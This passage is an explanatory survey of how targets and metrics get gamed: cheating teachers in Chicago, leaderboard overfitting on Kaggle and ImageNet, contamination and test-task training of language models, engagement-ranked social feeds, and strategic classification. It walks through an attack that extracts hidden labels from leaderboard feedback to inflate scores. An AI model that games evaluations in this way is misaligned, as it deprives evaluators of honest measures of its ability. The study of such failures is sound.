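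Suspicious answers and strange score swings can each occur without cheating, but in honest classes the two are largely unrelated. The share of classes with strange score swings barely changed across roughly the three-quarters with the least suspicious answers, then rose sharply among the most suspicious. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend to the most suspicious classes and counted the excess above it as cheating. They estimated that cheating happened in at least 4–5% of classrooms a year, with estimates ranging from 3.4 to 5.6% depending on the cut-offs they used.

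Simulations suggest the true figure was higher. When Jacob and Levitt changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught fewer than 60% of cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of classes where they simulated equally large gains from good teaching.

In 2002 the school system let them test the method directly. A few weeks after the annual test, more than 100 classes took another under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the classes' average gains since the previous year, in the test's standard score units.

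| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating, with large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspected of cheating to hide poor teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The average gain across the city on the first test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths. The suspected cheats lost most or all of their advantage over the average class, while the apparently good teachers kept nearly all of theirs.

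Cheating also responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it rose in low-achieving classes, which were most at risk, but not in average or higher-achieving ones. It was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where cheating would have involved two different tests.

### Scores on a second test

A retest with the same kind of questions exposes forged answers, but it doesn't show whether pupils have learned the subject or just how to take that kind of test. To find out, researchers compare the results with those from a different test of the same subject that carries no rewards or penalties. Real learning should raise both scores. When gains on the high-stakes test exceed gains on the other, researchers call the difference *score inflation*. Fresh test sets serve a similar purpose for AI models.

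*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found that maths and reading scores on the Iowa test rose sharply in Chicago after the accountability reforms, but scores on a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable gain. Jacob attributed the rise largely to skills specific to the Iowa test and to pupils trying harder. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, pre-emptively held more pupils back a year, and shifted effort away from science and social studies.

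If pupils do better on a test that counts than on one that doesn't, the gap does not prove that they learned nothing. They may have little reason to try on the second test, and the two tests may cover different parts of the subject.

Scores were also inflated outside Chicago. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared state tests with a national low-stakes assessment and found considerable inflation in several states. Florida looked better, because a comparison there found that scores and yearly gains on the high-stakes test closely tracked those on a low-stakes test. This correlation shows that much the same schools improved on both tests, but it would be just as strong if every school's high-stakes gains were inflated by the same amount.

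### Corruption, or improvement at a price

Campbell's reading is that targets corrupt what they measure. It accounts for the altered ambulance times, the lost eyesight and the cheating where the stakes were highest. It also fits the Chicago gains that did not appear on the state exam. It does not explain why English hospitals treated more patients, or why fewer of those patients died.

The other reading is that targets produced both real gains and some gaming. It explains why pressure led the same hospitals to admit more patients and to remove more names from their waiting lists, and why emergency departments could make pointless admissions while saving lives. It is weakest on people the targets did not count, since death rates among treated patients would not reveal harm to someone who went blind waiting for a follow-up appointment.

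On this evidence, the second reading fits the hospital waiting targets better and the first fits Chicago's scores, probably because a shorter wait is part of what patients want, whereas a correct test answer matters mainly as a sign of what a pupil knows. Propper and colleagues suggest other reasons for the hospitals' success: most people agreed that waits were too long, the government announced the falling limits years ahead, and hospitals also received more money, although the estimates remain robust after accounting for spending.

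Neither reading implies that the authorities had to accept the gaming. Jacob and Levitt thought ordinary exam security could have prevented much of the cheating cheaply. Bevan and Hood wanted independent audits of the data, unannounced visits, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would measure and when.

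## Contests on a fixed test set, 2010–2026

Machine-learning contests often have a second test built in, whereas Chicago had to arrange a special retest to find out which gains were real. Kaggle, a website that has hosted such contests since 2010, gives entrants a training set with the right answers and a test set without them. Entrants send in predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle immediately scores one part and shows the results on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the other part private until the contest ends, then uses them to decide the winner.

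Academic benchmarks usually have no second, hidden test set. Thousands of researchers score their models on the same published test set, read each other's results and try again. Statisticians had long advised keeping test data locked away, because a test score is reliably accurate only if the test data did not influence the model.

### How scores give away answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone who knows nothing about the subject of a contest can climb its leaderboard. Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no labels, and an entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. By luck, about half of them score slightly above 50%. The entrant discards the others and takes a majority vote of the rest for each label. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden labels a little more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined entry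 scores about 61%, although it would be right half the time on any other data.

An entrant who picked the best of the 1,000 random sets, as in best-of-n selection, would gain much less. The table gives approximate expected scores on the 4,000 labels. The true accuracy is 50% in every case.

| Random entries submitted | Best single entry | Majority vote built from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
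| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 81% |

The general error bounds differ in the same way. If people choose all k entries before seeing any scores, the chance that any score on n test examples is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The error therefore grows only with √(log k / n), where k is the number of scores and n is the number of test examples. With 10,000 test examples, one can be 95% sure that 1,000 scores are all within 2.3 percentage points of their true values, and that a million are all within 3.0 points.

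This formula fails when entries are *adaptive*, meaning that people use earlier scores to choose later entries. An adaptive entry already contains information about the test set. The error can then grow with √(k/n), so 1,000 times as many entries can make it about 32 times as large. Ordinary research is adaptive because people keep the settings that scored well and build on them.

### The Ladder

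Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give entrants less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, announces a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best one so far. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and then follows these steps:

1. Start with no best score.
2. Calculate the new entry's error rate on the test set.
3. If it is lower than the published best by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publish it as the new best.
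4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.
5. Return to step 2 for the next entry.

Here are five entries with a step size of 0.01:

| Entry | Error rate on the test set | Must be below | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | (first entry) | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.214 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The people who submitted entries 2 and 4 learn only that they did not improve by enough. Entry 4 may well have been a real improvement, and the method's drawback is that it does not report such improvements.

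Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with this step size the published best can change only about 100 times, however many entries arrive. That leaves relatively few possible sequences of feedback for an entrant to react to, and the formula for entries chosen in advance can cover all of them at once. With a suitable step size, the published best is very likely to stay within about

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

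of the true error rate of the best entry so far, up to a constant factor. The number of entries now matters only through its logarithm. The guarantee says nothing about the other entries. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptive entries, and the Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found an attack that still noticeably misled the Ladder. He improved the exponent from 1/3 to 2/5 by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores.

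Blum and Hardt also replayed a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid entries, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. The contest showed little sign of overfitting (fitting a model to the accidents of particular data), so there was little for the Ladder to prevent.

### New images for old tests

Four years later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked two of the most heavily reused test sets in the field. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often tuning their models directly on the test images.

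Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, taking images from the same sources and following the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of published models on the new sets.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the model's five highest-ranked labels, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

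But the order of the models hardly changed. The top model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth came first. Later models lost the least accuracy, though they should have lost the most if reuse had caused the drop, since researchers had tuned them against more earlier results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.69 times accuracy on the old one, minus 72.7 points. Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79% and 88% on the new one, so a lead of 5 points would grow to more than 8. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one.

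Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate image showed its intended class, then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the images workers had picked most often, but 12 points lower when they matched the rate at which workers picked the original images, a 14-point difference caused by a detail of how people cleaned the data.

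A simple model illustrates how scores can fall while the order survives. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in a particular S-shaped way, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Take σ = 1. Classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 score 76% and 92% when μ is 0, and 64% and 86% when μ is 0.5. Both do worse on the harder images, and the better one pulls further ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

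Their results would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Ruling that out would require new test data drawn in exactly the same way as the old.

### The Kaggle record

Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts, so comparing scores on the two can reveal overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Entrants saw only their public scores during the contest, so overfitting to the leaderboard should have raised those scores above the private ones.

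In most contests, the public and private scores nearly matched. The most popular contest judged by accuracy drew 35,247 entries. With that many entries, the random-guess attack could have added about 8 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size, yet the contest's public and private scores stayed close even among the top tenth of entries. In another large contest, the top entries' public scores were too high by about one point.

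Five of the 34 contests judged by accuracy had large gaps between the two scores. One had not split its data properly at random. The others had small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Hu and Tang's later experiments also show the danger of small test sets.

The contests showed some overfitting. Statistical tests found more and larger gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. In contests with hundreds of thousands of test examples, though, such tests detect differences too small to matter.

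### Why reuse did so little harm

The worst-case theory assumes someone who uses every score as cleverly as possible to extract the hidden labels. Most researchers want a model that works, and pay attention to a score mainly when it beats the previous record. Blum and Hardt point out that such researchers are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

Researchers also train similar networks on the same data with similar methods, and discard any that fail to learn the training set. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may leave too few distinct models for anyone to find one that fits the test set by accident.

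In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how often pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on an image. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. Two models that fail on the same images share the same good or bad luck, so testing the second adds little chance of an unusually lucky score. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models as before.

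That figure applies to models chosen in advance. For models chosen adaptively, they prove that similarity helps if the possible models are similar enough, a condition that is harder to check. They also cite evidence that having many classes protects a test set, and they expect the full explanation to combine several of these causes.

### Trusting the order more than the score

Moritz Hardt, who co-authored several of these studies, has since drawn on them to make a general argument about benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints, including the one based on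 Goodhart's law. He argues that benchmarks still drove progress because the rankings they produce carry over to other data, even though the scores do not.

The strongest evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This extends the finding from the rebuilt test sets, which covered only models that were already trained, to the designs themselves.

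A researcher choosing between two designs needs only a ranking, but a hospital needs to know how often a model will misread a scan. Results on the new ImageNet test suggest that a published accuracy figure could badly mislead the hospital.

### Language models that have prepared for the test

Hardt thinks the case is weaker for language models. ImageNet-era models all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on huge and often secret collections of text, which may include the test itself. This problem is called *contamination*. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews the evidence that it happens and that developers can miss it. A filter that searches for exact copies of test questions misses paraphrases and training data derived from the benchmark.

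Developers can also prepare a model for a test without training it on the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that does best on popular benchmarks. The researchers regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons unfair when some models have been prepared more than others.

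Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The older models improved much more, and the difference between old and new shrank to half a point on both tests.

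Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the original difference. The newer models had no advantage on two other benchmarks until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, which produced a similar gap. The newer models seem to have been better at that kind of question. The comparison holds computation fixed, so it leaves out the improvement that developers got from larger training runs.

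Unequal preparation also makes benchmarks rank models differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. Once every model had the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs.

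This remedy measures what a model could do after preparation, which suits a company that plans to adapt one. Someone who will use a model without adapting it may care more about the ordinary score. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

A benchmark score can also depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points with the choice of preparatory data. They instead trained models on the benchmark's own questions, first using the right answer to a single example and then rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote. Specially trained versions of one mathematics model had reported scores averaging 27 points above the original's, but nearly all of that lead disappeared after the models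 were trained this way. A version trained on a stronger model's outputs stayed ahead, so familiarity with the test did not explain all of the gains.

As an alternative to a fixed test set, researchers have proposed benchmarks that in each round add examples that current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

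### Luck at the top of the leaderboard

Luck affects the scores of even equally prepared models, so a leaderboard ranks the luckiest of several similar models first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, November 2026) estimated how much this *winner's curse* inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks for language models, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can solve 500 real software problems.

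Their method treats the benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger population and imitates drawing new samples:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on those tasks.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a full set of 500 tasks is less noisy than a draw of 268.

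The draws are smaller than the benchmark because, among closely matched models, part of each lead on the full 500 tasks is luck. Full-sized draws would make too much of each lead look real. The noise in smaller draws is large enough to outweigh these narrow leads.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, picked winners on one half and scored them on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winners' scores were off by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

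In February 2026, two systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. The correction for first place lowered both scores to 78.3%. That 0.9-point reduction was larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark of 50 tasks. Halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

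Xu and colleagues used the same draws to find the range of ranks that each system could plausibly hold. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of draws, and the third-placed system came first in 26%. Ranges covering at least 80% of the draws ran from first to sixth for both leaders. Xu and colleagues put neighbouring systems in one tier if all their ranges shared at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 systems, or 29 with ranges covering 99% of the draws. The benchmark's 500 tasks are too few to order the systems within a tier reliably, though those systems may not be equally good.

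The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. It would not account for any advantage from contamination, from a developer privately testing several variants before publishing one, or from coding tests that accept wrong solutions.

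## Feeds ranked by engagement, 2012–2026

A social media feed changes as the company adjusts it, unlike a test set of photographs, which stays the same however many models researchers run on it. The company ranks posts by how people responded to earlier ones, and publishers, politicians and video makers see which posts spread and produce more like them.

### How a feed is adjusted

When someone opens a feed, the platform's software gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to like each one, comment on it, share it or keep watching. Platforms call these responses *engagement*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least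 two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

A lot depends on the weights. In 2018 Facebook counted a like as 1 point, an emoji reaction as 5 and a substantial comment as 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on internal company documents. Here is how two invented posts would score with those weights:

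| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.55 |
| Political insult | 5% | 5% | 3% | 1.20 |

The insult gets about half as many responses as the photo but more than twice the score. Facebook also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, group members or strangers, so the photo could still rank higher if its multiplier were at least 2.2 times the insult's.

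Engineers compare sets of weights in A/B tests and ship the set that scores best on a metric such as time spent or daily users. They therefore use engagement both to order posts and to choose between ways of ordering them.

### From clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's recommendation software was optimized for clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes people looking for footage of a fight who clicked on a picture of a punch, found a man in his living room talking about it, and then tried another video, and another. Each click counted as a view, so views rose because people weren't finding what they wanted, as searches per user had during the bug at Bing.

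On 15 March 2012 YouTube began choosing its suggestions by how long people spend watching, or *watch time*. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but the number of visitors did not change and watch time rose. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge, took a call from someone who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and who would now have to go back to work. YouTube later extended the change to its search results, after experiments that it summed up as "less clicking, more watching".

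To adapt, some video makers shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them in 2012 that neither tactic would reliably work, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

Watch time was harder to raise with a misleading thumbnail, but *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube came to think the metric favoured outlandish and offensive videos. Bloomberg found that executives pursuing a target of a billion hours a day had failed to act on internal warnings about extreme and misleading videos.

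YouTube has since supplemented watch time with surveys. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company trains a model, in effect a reward model, to predict their ratings and tests it on answers held back from training.

People can also be pleased with a video that misinforms them. Bergen and Shaw cite a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. For news and information, YouTube therefore pays people to judge accuracy and trustworthiness, trains software to copy their judgements, and demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. YouTube says that after it started demoting these videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching the ones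 it recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and the company never worked out why. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour *meaningful social interactions* between friends and family. He said this would be better for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. According to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz read, another motive was fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

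According to an internal note described by KVIA, Facebook ran experiments to help set the weights, in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write. This was a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, but the weights that reporters published don't distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones.

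The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen as expected, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse.

In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti's staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed also had its own reasons to object, since it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year.

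Political parties said much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new ranking for the increase. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

An outside analysis is better evidence that Facebook's users rewarded negative posts than that parties changed their behaviour as a result. Dominik Batorski, who founded a social media analytics firm, examined Polish parties' official pages for a Washington Post report reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture had done well before then. But one of the two main parties had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the other's main page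 became more positive after 2018. He left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place.

An A/B test would probably have missed any such change. Both groups of users in a test see posts by the same publishers and parties, who have little reason to adapt to a formula that ranks posts for only a small share of their audience. They adapt after the company starts using it for everyone.

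Among several repairs, Facebook weakened the part of the formula that promoted posts people were likely to comment on or share further down a long chain of reshares. It did this for posts about politics and health in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed going further, and Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. According to a memo about the meeting, however, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the metric that had caused the problem.

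Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry emoji in stages, to zero by October 2020. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that every emoji reaction had counted five times as much as a like from 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), company data scientists found that after the weight reached zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before. The Cato Institute objected to the focus on anger because people had used the "love" emoji 25 to 30 times as often. Both findings could be right if angry reactions were rare overall but common on posts with misinformation or disturbing content. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions.

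### What people see

A feed might be full of angry posts because its owner follows angry people. To separate that from the effect of the ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

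The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each). Readers also felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets (by 0.17). Earlier tests at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, but when asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the ranked ones only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and the political ones 0.18 lower.

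Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and it still contained about as much hostility towards opponents as Twitter's. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with a larger supply might get different results.

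### What people believe

A feeling reported straight after reading a tweet may not last. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested for lasting effects around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Facebook's owner, Meta. The researchers replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, the chronological feed had not significantly changed their political knowledge or their *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

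*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why switching a ranking off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved the other way did not change their views, and neither group's affective polarisation changed. The ranked feed had led its new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

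The users who started with the chronological feed were a minority who had chosen it, and they may have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. The result also applies to X's whole ranking system under its owner at the time, so it does not show that engagement weights caused the conservative tilt.

Researchers have had more success reducing polarisation by re-ranking a feed for that purpose. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find hostile political posts and change their position in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Showing users fewer of these posts narrowed the gap between their feelings for the two parties by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

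In the largest such experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person got the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value, and the other with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 outlets.

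Across all five, the gap in feelings shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States. The overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when their feeds included added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

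The evidence on polarisation is not strong by itself. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation was statistically significant only at the 5% level. If none of the outcomes had changed, ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. But polarisation fell under all five alternatives, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

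The effects on use were small and mixed. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. At least on X, the existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, so they could not show how publishers and politicians would respond if a new ranking applied to everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that response to increase the benefit. Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that producers may also exploit a formula in ways its designers did not foresee.

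### Whether metrics are the problem

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that failures like these follow from how most AI works. Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a numerical measure of error, so the measure is a target from the start. Because AI optimises efficiently, they expect it to make the familiar problems with targets worse. They cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who said that watch time favoured conspiracy theories because people who think the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

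Thomas and Uminsky also object to the data platforms use. Companies can count this week's clicks much more easily than they can measure trust over several years. They count those clicks on sites designed to be addictive, where people's choices may be poor evidence of what they would want elsewhere. Thomas and Uminsky cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who likened recommendation software to a school cafeteria that keeps serving sweet and fatty food because children keep eating it.

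The platforms reply that engagement is evidence of what users value. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who watches 20 minutes of Wimbledon highlights but only a few seconds of a video of someone discussing the match. YouTube also denies that engagement depends on bad content. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

That result supports both sides, because it suggests that a platform can remove some bad content without lowering its engagement metric, but also that YouTube had not found this improvement through its usual rounds of adjustment, even though it raised the company's own metric. The Twitter audit shows most clearly where engagement works as a guide to what users want. Users slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking selected overall, but disliked the political tweets it selected.

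Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once without combining them into a single score, listening to users' own accounts, and involving the people affected. The first recommendation is hard to follow in a feed, because the software has to weigh signals against one another to put posts in order. In September 2026 YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that no metric was a good indicator of value on its own, and that the weights varied between people, between devices and over time. PPC Land, which reported the interview, noted that YouTube published no data to support this account. X had released its ranking code in January, but with the weights removed.

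## Retraining when the people scored respond, 2016–2026

Banks, schools and welfare offices use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a place or a payment, and the people they score can adapt to the models as publishers adapt to a feed. A bank trains its model on past applicants, who had no reason to tailor their behavior to it. Later applicants may find out what raises their score and do more of it. The bank can retrain the model on the new data, and applicants can then adapt again. Since 2016 researchers have studied two approaches to this problem. One is to design a model that accounts for people's responses in advance, and the other is to keep retraining until the model and the responses stop changing.

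### A published rule and its price

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Parents who learned of this could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game between an institution and the people it classifies:

1. The institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, such as the number of books they own.
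2. Each person sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost that both sides know.
3. The institution applies the rule to the changed features.
4. The decision counts as correct if it matches what the person's original features deserved.

Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection in this game, so people change their features only if doing so costs less than 2.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example with one feature, a score. Everyone with an original score of 50 or more is qualified, so a cutoff of 50 would classify everyone correctly if scores were fixed. Suppose each extra point costs 0.8 units. People will raise their scores by one or two points if that gets them accepted, but not by three, because the cost of 2.4 is more than acceptance is worth to them. The table shows the result with one person at each whole-number score.

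| Bar | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Total cost for all qualified people to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Those at 48 and 49 | None | 0 |
| 51 | The one at 49 | None | 0.8 |
| 52 | None | None | 2.4 |
| 53 | None | The one at 50 | 4.8 |

An institution that cares only about correct decisions will choose 52. It then accepts the same people it would have accepted at 50 if nobody could buy points, but those at 50 and 51 now have to pay to be accepted, even though they were already qualified. "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" (2019), by Smitha Milli and three co-authors, calls the average cost to qualified people the *social burden* and shows that an institution increases it by protecting its own accuracy in this way.

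They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. If gaining a point takes some people 1.2 units instead of 0.8, they can gain only one. A bar of 52 will then reject a qualified person at 50 who needs 1.2 units per point, and accept an equally qualified person who needs 0.8.

With a single score, the institution only has to decide how far to raise the bar. With many features the problem can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs of the form

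c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)),

where x is a person's original set of features and y the new one. Book buying fits this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, they proved that even finding a nearly best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

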